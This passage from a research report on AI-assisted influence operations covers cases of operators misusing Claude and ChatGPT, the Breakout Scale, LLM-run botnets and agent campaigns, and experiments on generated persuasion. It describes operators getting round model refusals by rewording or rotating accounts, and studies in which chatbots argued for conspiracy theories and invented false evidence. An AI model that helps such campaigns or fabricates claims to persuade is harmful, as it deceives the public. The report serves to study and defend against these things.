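The models refused some of the operators' requests. One operator wanted Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, so the operator attributed the accusation to anonymous sources instead. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. In Malaysia, Claude identified one document as material for political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on. Refusals blocked particular texts but seldom ended an operation. Bans also failed to stop some operators. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Stop News, which OpenAI disrupted in 2024, was active again in 2025.

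### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a model

Prompts show what operators wanted from a model, but not how much it helped them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, 2025) examines how much a model helped DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as a Washington news outlet. In September 2023 the site began using a language model to rewrite articles from elsewhere, so the researchers could compare the site before and after the change.

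After the site switched to using a language model, it published more articles and covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment with articles from both periods, readers found the later ones about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The model therefore let the site produce more articles that could start cascades, without making each one less convincing. That saves a propagandist work, though more persuasive articles would have been a bigger gain.

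A before-and-after comparison of one site cannot prove that the model caused all of these changes. If the operators had hired staff or received more money that month, output would have risen anyway. The war in Gaza also began a few weeks after the switch, which could have widened the range of topics at any news site. This problem affects the finding on persuasiveness less because readers judged the articles themselves. But readers may not share an article they find convincing, and the experiment did not measure the reproduction number R.

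### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale to compare how far operations reached. Ben Nimmo, now principal investigator at OpenAI, devised the scale and published it in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, an American research institute. A breakout occurs when content spreads beyond the community where the operators planted it. The scale has six levels, which the invented story about poisoned tap water can illustrate.

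- **Category One:** The story stays on one platform, in the community where it began. Twenty fake accounts repeat it in one Facebook group and nobody else takes it up.
- **Category Two:** Either the story breaks out on one platform, or it appears on several without breaking out on any. Members of other Facebook groups start sharing it, or the fake accounts copy it to Telegram and X, where people ignore it.
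- **Category Three:** The story is on several platforms and breaks out on more than one of them, but it has not reached the mainstream media. Real residents are passing it around on Facebook and Telegram.
- **Category Four:** Mainstream media pick the story up as if it were genuine. The local newspaper prints it.
- **Category Five:** A politician, celebrity or other prominent person amplifies it.
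- **Category Six:** The story leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it carries a call for violence. The mayor shuts off the water.

The category records the highest point a story reached, not how many people saw it or believed it. A story can reach Category Four by appearing in a newspaper with 900 readers, while a video with 900,000 views may stay in Category Two if the viewers already followed the channel. The category also does not depend on who or what wrote the text.

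Raters also have some latitude. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those accounts. By Nimmo's definitions, this looks more like Category Two. Anthropic put the Iranian exile group's operation in Category Two even though it had its own television and shortwave radio. The operation in the Central African Republic also had a friendly radio station, but Anthropic put it in Category Four, partly because local news outlets had carried its material. A difference of one category between two operations therefore means little, particularly if different companies rated them.

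### How the cases compare

| Operation | Where the content went | Category | What is known of the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | Fake accounts on X | One | Little or no visible engagement |
| Kenyan posts | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One | No sign of real people taking it up |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Fake accounts | Two | Little attention outside its own network |
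| LKM's news sites | About 70 sites and more than 300 X accounts | Two | Little visible engagement |
| Stop News | Websites, X, YouTube, TikTok | Two | About 255,000 views for 50 YouTube videos |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Social media | Two | Few likes, views or replies |
| International Burke Institute | Own website, social media, Telegram | Three (low end) | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
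| Bogus Bylines, articles | More than a dozen real outlets | Four | One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers |
| Central African Republic | Local radio, Telegram, local news | Four | Daily FM broadcasts |
| Dark Clark | Schools, Peruvian and Polish press | Five | A response from a member of the European Parliament |

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI rated the two Chinese campaigns a 1 and a 2. OpenAI gave the 1 to Tech and Tariffs, so Data Center Bandwagon must have received the 2.

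Dark Clark reached the highest level of any operation OpenAI has disrupted, and its best-known success used quite old-fashioned methods. By the operators' own account, in May 2026 they wrote to schools in Lima from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, and a Polish report followed. In response, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

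Nothing in that chain depended on a language model. The operation also ran a research organisation, the Social Research Center, through a fake manager called "Mia Clark". *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the center published more than 60 articles. Many contained original research by paid employees in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Category Five therefore measures what the whole operation achieved, not how much ChatGPT contributed.

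The International Burke Institute is a similar case at a lower level. Its website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. When OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts, it found that 34 were copied from elsewhere and that one, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. UNICEF denied the site's claim that it was a partner, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The institute looked respectable mostly because of copying and false attribution, and ChatGPT was used mainly to write posts advertising it.

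The model probably mattered more in Bogus Bylines, because editors had to accept the articles and clumsy English would have been a reason to refuse them. Linvill told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians, because it helped them write language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier. The seven writers placed almost 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026, at least 21 of them in Middle East Monitor, a British-based site. The last appeared in the month before the US midterm elections, but the campaign was mainly about the war between the United States and Iran and less about American politics.

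The ratings have risen over time. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that none of the five operations OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above Category Two. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could increase volume and improve translation but did not solve the main problem, distribution. The two operations of October 2026 solved it, one through a trusted supplier of articles and the other through a forged official letter. OpenAI observed that they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

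### Real media against fake accounts

OpenAI concludes from the 30 operations it examined that those that land content in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. Anthropic found something similar. Most of the content it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement, and the material had the widest real reach where state media broadcast it on radio or television.

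The earlier cascade example gives a reason to expect this. An account with a large following started cascades that averaged 101 posts, and a new account with almost no followers started cascades that averaged 1.1. If each article placed in a real outlet did as well as the first account, a hundred articles would lead to 10,100 posts, 10,000 of them by other people. Unknown accounts posting 8,913 articles, the number LKM published, would start cascades totaling about 9,800 posts, but other people would write only about 890 of them. The share counts are invented, but a ninetyfold advantage in volume can easily fail to make up for the lack of an audience.

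However, this result is partly built into the Breakout Scale, which puts any operation whose story the mainstream media pick up in Category Four, above operations on social media, however few people read the article. A fair test would compare audiences, and the few available figures do not all show larger audiences for real media. Stop News averaged about 5,100 views per video on YouTube but stayed in Category Two, because OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the press had cited them. A Telegram post that Anthropic traced from Claude to a Russian state-media channel in Moldova had about 2,000 views. Most followers of a Facebook page never see a given post, so the outlet with nearly 2 million followers there may have reached far fewer people than that number suggests.

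Bogus Bylines offers the best comparison because the same people tried both methods. Their comments attracted very little attention, while editors accepted their articles and some outlets promoted them on their own accounts. That supports OpenAI's conclusion, though a long article revised to suit one publication also takes more effort than a comment produced in a batch. The method's value also depends on how many pitches were rejected. Placing 100 articles is impressive if the operators sent 150 pitches, but much less so if they sent 5,000.

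Apparent placements can also be fake. OpenAI initially put Stop News in Category Three in 2024, largely because British websites seemed to have "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add their material to the sites without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

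Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian operation active since 2023, shows that a story can spread widely without first convincing an editor. VIGINUM counted 77 of its campaigns up to March 2025. Typically, a video presents a supposed whistle-blower or document, an obscure account or a paid foreign outlet publishes it, invented news sites report on it, and influencers share it. One of these sites, DCWeekly, which Wack and colleagues studied, helped spread the false story in late 2023 that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts with American aid money. The BBC found that members of the US Congress had repeated the story, which puts it in Category Five by Nimmo's definitions.

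OpenAI's conclusion is therefore probably right about fake accounts but a little too narrow about the alternative. The successful operations reached audiences that a newspaper editor, radio station or politician had already built, which fits the earlier evidence on superspreaders. A language model cannot supply such an audience, but it can help an operator approach those who have one, as it did with the Iranian pitches.

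### What the companies can and cannot see

A model company can see an operation produce text but sees very little of how that text is distributed. Anthropic acknowledges that it can no longer observe a campaign directly once it goes live, and then depends on public posts and other investigators. In one operation, which Anthropic traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. In its overview of trends, Anthropic refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

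Each company can also see only how its own models are used. The makers of Stop News used other firms' tools for their videos, and OpenAI could not tell which. An investigation by All Eyes on Wagner, a group that tracks Russian influence in Africa, found invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, was paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic linked its case in the Central African Republic to Politology. OpenAI found hints of a connection between Politology and Dark Clark, whose operators claimed credit for activities previously linked to Politology, but it could not establish that the same organisation was behind both. One of those activities, according to Lautman, was a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs.

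Companies can close some of these gaps by sharing what they find. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how a report by Anthropic enabled OpenAI to connect an operation there with one it had disrupted the year before. Sharing does not help with models that operators run on their own computers, and OpenAI has found that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasises using Chinese models with freely downloadable weights this way.

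The published cases are not a representative sample even of the operations that companies detect. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so the proportion that reached Category Three or higher is not a success rate. Early bans, by contrast, lower the ratings. Nimmo told KPBS (2025) that OpenAI had largely disrupted that year's operations early, before they reached large audiences, and Anthropic also stopped LKM early. Some low ratings may therefore reflect early bans more than poor methods, and an undetected operation would have had longer to find readers.

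Operators' own figures can't be trusted unless someone checks them. Dark Clark's operators exaggerated some of their successes to their superiors and took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The Malaysian system displayed millions of views for a government official's account, but its settings let a customer order artificial views, and Anthropic saw a request for one million of them on the prime minister's account. Follower counts can also mislead. In a separate case, OpenAI found an X account with 17,000 followers that had tweeted for three days in 2014 under another name and then not again until 2024. The operators had probably taken over someone else's account and its followers.

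CyberScoop notes that OpenAI has a stake in American data centres because it wants to build them, and the Data Center Bandwagon campaign attacked such projects. OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda caused public opposition to data centres, and its low rating for the campaign weakens any attempt to cite the campaign as evidence for that claim.

Even a correct rating does not show whether anybody changed their mind. Experiments can measure that by asking people for their views before and after showing them generated messages, but a threat report cannot. The schools in Lima held an event because they believed the education authority had instructed them to. This shows that the forgery deceived the schools, but not what the pupils came to think of Ukraine. The Polish politician who reacted to the news may already have been looking for an argument against Bandera's admirers. NPR quotes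 OpenAI's judgement that the fake "both fed on, and fed into" existing tensions between Poles and Ukrainians, and the rating cannot separate the two.

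## Accounts run by language models

An operator can connect a language model directly to a social media account and let it post without approving each message. Software picks a post to answer, sends it to the model and publishes the reply. Such an account can hold a conversation, which older automated accounts could not do convincingly, and one operator can run hundreds of them. But nobody catches the model's mistakes before they appear in public, and such mistakes exposed one of the first documented networks of these accounts.

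### Bots before language models

A social bot is an account that software controls at least in part. The bots of the 2010s mostly followed fixed instructions to repost, follow, like or send stock phrases. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) collected 13.6 million tweets from between May 2016 and March 2017 that linked to 120 websites that routinely published false or misleading stories. They used a detection program to estimate which accounts were automated. In a random sample of the accounts, 6% were probably bots, and they had posted 31% of the tweets, about seven times as many per account as the other accounts.

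Bots were most common among the sharers in the first few seconds after an article appeared. If the reproduction number R is constant, an early share leads to no more resharing than a late one. Extra early copies can still keep a story from dying out by chance, and they may make it look popular to readers or to the platform's ranking system. Shao and colleagues conjecture that early exposure helps an article go viral, but they examined timing only for the 1,000 most viral stories. If bots promoted every article from these sites just as quickly, including the many that nobody else shared, their early presence would not explain why some went viral.

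The bots also tended to mention prominent users. One account tagged Donald Trump 19 times, always with a link to a false story that illegal immigrants had cast millions of votes. Tagging celebrities makes sense for an account with few followers, because one retweet would give it a much larger audience. Ordinary people retweeted links from probable bots almost as often as links from other people.

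Shao and colleagues also found that when bots tweeted an article more, people's tweets about it rose more than proportionally, which they interpret as amplification. But bots may also have joined in on stories that people already liked. The same pattern did not appear for fact-checkers' articles, though bot operators have little reason to promote those. In the bot-removal test on true and false news, bots sped up the spread of both about equally, and *Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources* notes other cases where bots were clearly present but seemed to have little effect.

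### The fox8 botnet

In 2023 ChatGPT often refused forbidden requests with a stock sentence containing "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand. About three quarters probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT, but some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, all registered within two days in February 2023. The sites, one of them called fox8.news, took their articles from outlets such as Forbes and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer then searched for every account that linked to any of the three sites and found 1,140.

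The accounts posted selfies stolen from other sites, followed one another, and mixed original tweets, replies and retweets in similar proportions. Most were more than seven years old, so the operator had probably acquired them from someone else. They tweeted most often about cryptocurrency. Bots in the network were about 12 times as likely to reply to one another as accounts in a comparison group were. These replies made the accounts look more popular than they were.

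Yang and Menczer found 1,205 tweets whose text revealed that ChatGPT had written them. In 81% of them, ChatGPT had refused to write something harmful or hateful. Harmless requests rarely produce a refusal, so this figure doesn't show that most of the operator's requests were harmful. Another 12% came from requests that the model could not carry out, such as looking at a particular tweet. Many of these were replies, which suggests that the operator was using ChatGPT to hold conversations. A simpler program probably controlled when the accounts posted and whom they followed.

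The botnet had a small audience. Each account had 74 followers on average, about 14 of them other members of the network. The remaining 60 per account add up to some 69,000 outside followers, counting anyone who followed two accounts twice. The study describes the accounts' behaviour but not its effect on readers, so it provides evidence that the method worked technically, but not that it persuaded anyone. A standard bot detector missed nearly all the accounts, and the operators could have hidden them from this search too by filtering out the telltale phrase. More careful operators may have been active undetected at the time.

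### Agents that run whole campaigns

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to operate other software and complete multi-step tasks. In September 2026 the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used agents for influence campaigns. According to the article, hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and coordinated their messages. Most of the operators had turned off the safeguards in the Chinese models they used, which anyone can download and modify, so refusals like those that exposed fox8 would be much less likely. The article relies largely on unnamed US officials and security researchers, and people who knew the campaigns called them crude.

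The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports that IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, ran about 1,000 fake accounts that posted both for and against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, before an election. Maor Sellek, one of its founders, said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, but that only about 1,000 were working. He said the agents left comments to attract engagement, without much success, and described the project as defensive research into how others could misuse such models. Even if he is right, the project shows that a private company could have agents run about 1,000 live accounts. His claim about engagement is harder to assess, because a company accused of manipulating an election debate has a reason to play down its effect.

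Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, wrote the following month that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. The difference is partly one of definition, because they reserve the word "swarm" for agents that keep lasting identities or roles, divide up the work and adapt as they go. A centrally managed network of fake personas does not qualify, even if a model writes every word. The agents in the New York Times report coordinated their messages, but the campaigns were crude and may not have adapted much to their readers. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect teams of people and models to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, and models supplying volume, translation and varied wording.

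In August 2026, X identified 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which posted against AI, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Such a count doesn't show how many accounts used a language model, because a bot can also repost human-written text or fill in a template.

### How agents could fake a consensus

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) gives the main argument for expecting something worse than more spam. It describes groups of agents that remember past conversations, pursue a shared goal while wording their posts differently, and respond to readers with little human oversight. Such a group could post the same story in many separate communities, adapting it to each one's style, and have its accounts like one another's posts. People are often influenced by what others around them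 seem to think, so some would accept the story and repeat it, adding real people's posts to those from the fake accounts.

Accounts run by language models do damage because readers mistake them for independent sources. Suppose a reader gives a rumour a 10% chance of being true, and thinks any account is three times as likely to repeat it if it is true than if it is false. One post should raise her estimate to 25%, and three independent posts should raise it to 75%. If one operator runs all three accounts and would have posted the rumour whether or not it was true, the posts are no evidence for it, and her estimate should stay at 10%.

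Schroeder, Cha and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and some of the evidence they cite is a reason for caution. They cite research on the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They suggest that models could overcome the cost and slow pace of human staff. But if the campaign failed because hardly anyone outside a small group saw it, the agents would have to win followers as well as produce text more cheaply.

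The same difficulty affects the prediction that swarms might run millions of small experiments to find and spread the most successful wordings. If 1% of viewers share one version and 1.2% share another, a standard test needs about 43,000 views of each, or 86,000 in total, to detect the difference reliably. The entire fox8 botnet had about 69,000 outside followers, so it could not have completed this test in a single round even if every one of them had seen a post. Larger differences take fewer views to detect, and telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 per version. Experiments would therefore help an operator who already has an audience much more than one who is still building it.

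Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect that if AI-written posts fill people's feeds, users and ranking systems may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. That would weaken networks of unknown accounts, but it would also shift attention from ordinary people to existing superspreaders.

A false consensus could still matter even if it persuaded few ordinary users. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio remains the most widely used news source in the 38 African countries covered by a recent survey. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that internet users there include many journalists, politicians and religious leaders. If they mistake a staged debate for public opinion and discuss it on the radio, listeners will hear the claim without the clues that might have shown it was staged.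 This is also a prediction, but it resembles the documented operations that reached people through established media.

### Three accounts and one controller

Complex contagion is the clearest example of what a group of accounts can do that a single account cannot. Suppose Farid follows 100 accounts and starts repeating a claim once he has seen it from three of them. Each genuine account independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of posting the claim this week. An operator who wants to spread the claim runs some of the 100 accounts and has each one post it in different words.

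| Operator's accounts among the 100 | Chance that Farid sees the claim from at least three accounts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 0.45% |
| 2 | 9.3% |
| 3 | 100% |

Farid is very unlikely to adopt the claim if one false account repeats it, but certain to adopt it if three do. His rule is sensible, but the three accounts were a single source. Older bots could also have supplied three accounts, but identical messages from accounts that never talk about anything else look like copies. A language model can give each account its own style, interests and history of conversations, so Farid has less reason to suspect that they are connected.

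How many people follow several of the operator's accounts also depends on how the followers are distributed. Suppose the operator runs 100 accounts in a town of 10,000 people, and each account has 100 local followers. If the followers are a random selection, about 790 people will follow at least three of the accounts. Doubling the number of accounts raises this to about 3,200. But the operator could reach 3,333 people with the original 100 accounts by getting each of them to follow exactly three. Agents that coordinate would have an advantage in doing this over the same number working separately.

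Once Farid repeats the claim, his followers can see it from a real person. A friend who had seen it from only two of the operator's accounts has now seen it from three sources too, and the claim can begin to spread among people the operator had not fully reached.

The example assumes that Farid sees every post and trusts strangers as much as friends. If he counts only people he has met, even 50 false accounts have no effect. Real people probably fall in between. No field study has yet measured how many people adopt a false claim because several AI-run accounts repeated it.

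### Infiltration, deception and flooding in a simulation

Researchers cannot ethically release thousands of fake accounts into a real community, so some use simulations instead. *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes one built from the follower network of 10,006 real Twitter accounts that had shared news in 2017, with about 500 fake accounts added. Each simulated user follows simple rules and is not run by a language model.

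At each step a user either writes a new post or reshares one of the 15 most recent posts in their feed, with equal probability. The chance of choosing a particular post to reshare is proportional to its appeal × its engagement × its recency. Engagement is the number of times that accounts the user follows have shared it. Every post also has a quality score, which users cannot see, and the fake accounts' posts always have a quality of zero. The researchers varied three tactics separately and measured the average quality of everything in the real users' feeds:

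- Infiltration is the probability that a real user follows any given fake account.
- Deception is the probability that a fake account's post has the highest possible appeal.
- Flooding multiplies the exposure that fake accounts' posts receive.

Infiltration did the most damage. Flooding also lowered quality, while making the posts more appealing mattered less. Appeal has no effect until a post reaches someone's feed, and a simplified example suggests that its effect is limited even then. If a feed has 15 posts with the same appeal, engagement and recency, and one comes from a fake account, the user reshares that one 6.7% of the time. Giving it the highest possible appeal, about six times the average, raises the figure to 30%. With five fake posts of ordinary appeal, the user would reshare a fake one 33% of the time, and four genuine posts would be pushed out of view.

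Truong and colleagues therefore suggest that novelty may not be the main reason false news goes viral, as Vosoughi and colleagues had proposed. Their simulation shows only that infiltration would be enough to produce such an effect. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) describes an earlier version that, depending on its settings, could reproduce data in which reliable and unreliable articles spread equally well or data in which false news spread further. Because the model can fit either result, fitting one of them gives it little support. False news also still spread further on Twitter in the bot-removal test, which counts against infiltration as the explanation.

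In the earlier version, quality fell abruptly once about 1% of real users followed each fake account. With 500 fake accounts, this means the average user follows five of them. At 10%, the level Truong and colleagues used to compare different targets, the average user follows 50, alongside about 180 real accounts. No known botnet has come close to 10% across a whole platform. Small communities are more vulnerable. If all 60 outside followers of a typical fox8 account had belonged to one community of 10,000 people, they would have made up 0.6% of it.

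In the simulations, fake accounts also did less harm overall when they concentrated on influential users. Those users' feeds filled up with poor posts, but most other people saw fewer of them. This seems to conflict with the real bots' habit of mentioning celebrities. In the earlier version, however, targeting influential users was slightly more harmful than random targeting when infiltration was low, as it is for most real bots. An operator may also care more about reaching one journalist or group of voters than about the average feed.

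Truong and colleagues assume simple contagion, so repeated sharing makes a post more likely to be chosen, but nobody waits for a set number of sources. Farid does, and in his town concentrating the false accounts on fewer people worked much better than scattering them. The better strategy therefore depends on how people respond to repetition, which researchers have to assume before running a simulation.

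### Simulations with language models as users

Researchers can use a language model to simulate each user instead of writing the sharing rule themselves. *Large Language Model-driven Multi-Agent Simulation for News Diffusion Under Different Network Structures* (2024) gives each simulated user personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and a place in a network. The model's output determines whether that user forwards a false story. The spread depended on the users' personalities and the shape of the network, and measures against false news worked better in some networks than in others. Later simulations based on a real Twitter community reproduced some broad features of how rumours spread there.

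In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated an influence operation in which language models played the manipulators and came to coordinate their behaviour. This supports the prediction that agents could organise parts of a campaign among themselves, but the simulation does not show how real users or a platform's security team would respond.

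All these simulations are weakest in how well they resemble people. A plausible overall pattern of spread does not establish that resemblance, because quite different sharing rules can produce similar curves. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) applies a stricter test by checking whether models reproduce the known links between a person's characteristics and their tendency to believe or share false claims. It found that the models gave people's attitudes too much weight and their social networks too little.

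That bias is a particular problem for studying fake consensus. A simulated user who responds mainly to whether a story suits their politics, and hardly at all to how many contacts have shared it, will not behave like Farid. The simulation would then underestimate the influence of three coordinated accounts, and might overestimate how readily a single well-aimed post spreads. Adding more simulated users would not correct the error, because they would all share the model's bias.

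These simulations may be better at predicting how AI-run accounts treat one another, because the simulated users and the real ones are then both language models. The fox8 bots were already replying to each other in 2023. Researchers would still need to use the operators' instructions and modified models, since a standard chatbot might refuse requests that a model without safeguards would carry out.

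## How much generated messages and conversations change belief

A text that convinces more readers could raise the reproduction number R, but only if people who believe a story are more likely to share it. Suppose each post reaches 40 people, and 3% of those who believe it repost it, compared with 1% of the others. If b is the fraction of readers who believe it, then

R = 40 × [0.03b + 0.01(1 − b)] = 0.4 + 0.8b

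If half the readers believe the story, R, the average number of reposts each post leads to, is 0.8, and the average cascade has five posts. If a better-written version convinces 60%, R rises to 0.88 and the average cascade to 8.3 posts. But if believers and non-believers reposted equally often, the better version would spread no further. People also share stories because they find them surprising or useful in an argument, so changing what people believe doesn't necessarily change what they share. Most experiments on generated text measure only belief.

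### Single messages

An early test used GPT-3, which OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run from Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style, and had it write three new articles. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each read articles on two of the six topics and rated how much they agreed with the main claim on all six. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico.

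Among people who had not read about a topic, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. Propagandists can already write articles themselves, so the effect of using a model is the difference between the last two figures. If agreement is used as the measure of belief in the formula above, R is 0.78 for the original articles and 0.75 for GPT-3's, and cascades average 4.5 and 4.0 posts. An operator could easily make up that difference by publishing more.

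A little human work closed the gap. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended claim, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%. Prompts in better English raised it to 46.4%. When the researchers also kept only the best of the three articles on each topic, it reached 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda. However, they chose the best articles using the readers' answers, so part of that lead is probably luck.

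These effects are large partly because many readers had probably never considered the claims before, and they answered right after reading. Newer models have had smaller effects on more familiar questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 200-word messages about political issues by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved British adults by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Goldstein and colleagues used a different measure, counting the people who agreed rather than averaging how far everyone moved. Neither result suggests that a generated article is much more convincing than a competent human one, and *Generative propaganda* found the same for the real propaganda site DCWeekly.

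### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

Unlike an article, a chatbot can respond to a reader's own reasons, a particular advantage with conspiracy narratives because each believer may rely on different claims. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had more than 2,000 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds of messages. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

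Many of those theories were old, so the model had probably learned the standard rebuttals in training. New theories spread within days of an event, before anyone knows much about it. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the method on such theories in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran the first experiment, with 472 participants, within 11 days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The second, with 1,042 participants, took place within eight days of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants suspected a conspiracy.

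A conversation with the chatbot lowered participants' belief in their own theory by about 7 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about something else, and by about 6 points more than a list of the known facts. In the Trump case, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on advising people not to draw conclusions yet.

The effects on later beliefs were mixed. When a second gunman was caught near Trump two months later, participants from the debunking group had about half the odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a mass shooting at a Michigan church, and the debunking group was as suspicious as the others. It scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but that result was barely statistically significant.

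### Conversations that strengthen them

The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. A fact-checking program rated 91% of the theories false. The researchers registered their plans in advance for all but the third experiment.

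The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that chance could explain. In the debunking group, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the other group. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, and its safeguards made almost no difference. The model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it had been told to, and raised belief by 11.9 points.

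In the first experiment, people came to trust AI more even when the chatbot misled them. Their trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after it argued for a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 after it argued against one. Participants also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative. The second experiment found a similar difference in trust, but it was too small to rule out chance. One explanation is that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the chatbot agreed with them when it argued for the theory and contradicted them when it argued against it.

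Afterwards, everyone who had heard the case for a theory learned that the chatbot might have lied, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In an extreme case from the second experiment, one participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10. Such beliefs can therefore be corrected, at least when the correction comes within minutes from a chatbot that has the whole transcript. Someone misled by a propagandist's chatbot is unlikely to get such a correction.

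In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11. The model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model kept 64% of its earlier effect by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Such arguments would be hard to fact-check, because each statement can be true while the conclusion is false.

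This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers recruited the groups separately, and people in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average. But debunking worked about equally well in both groups, so the new participants were not simply harder to persuade.

The fourth experiment tested four newer models with their standard safeguards and allowed them to invent evidence. Participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it.

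| Model | Belief change, arguing for | Belief change, arguing against | False claims when arguing for | Change in people willing to share a post supporting the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | Not measured |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | Not measured |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% | +8.8 points |
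| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% | +4.1 points |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% | +8.5 points |
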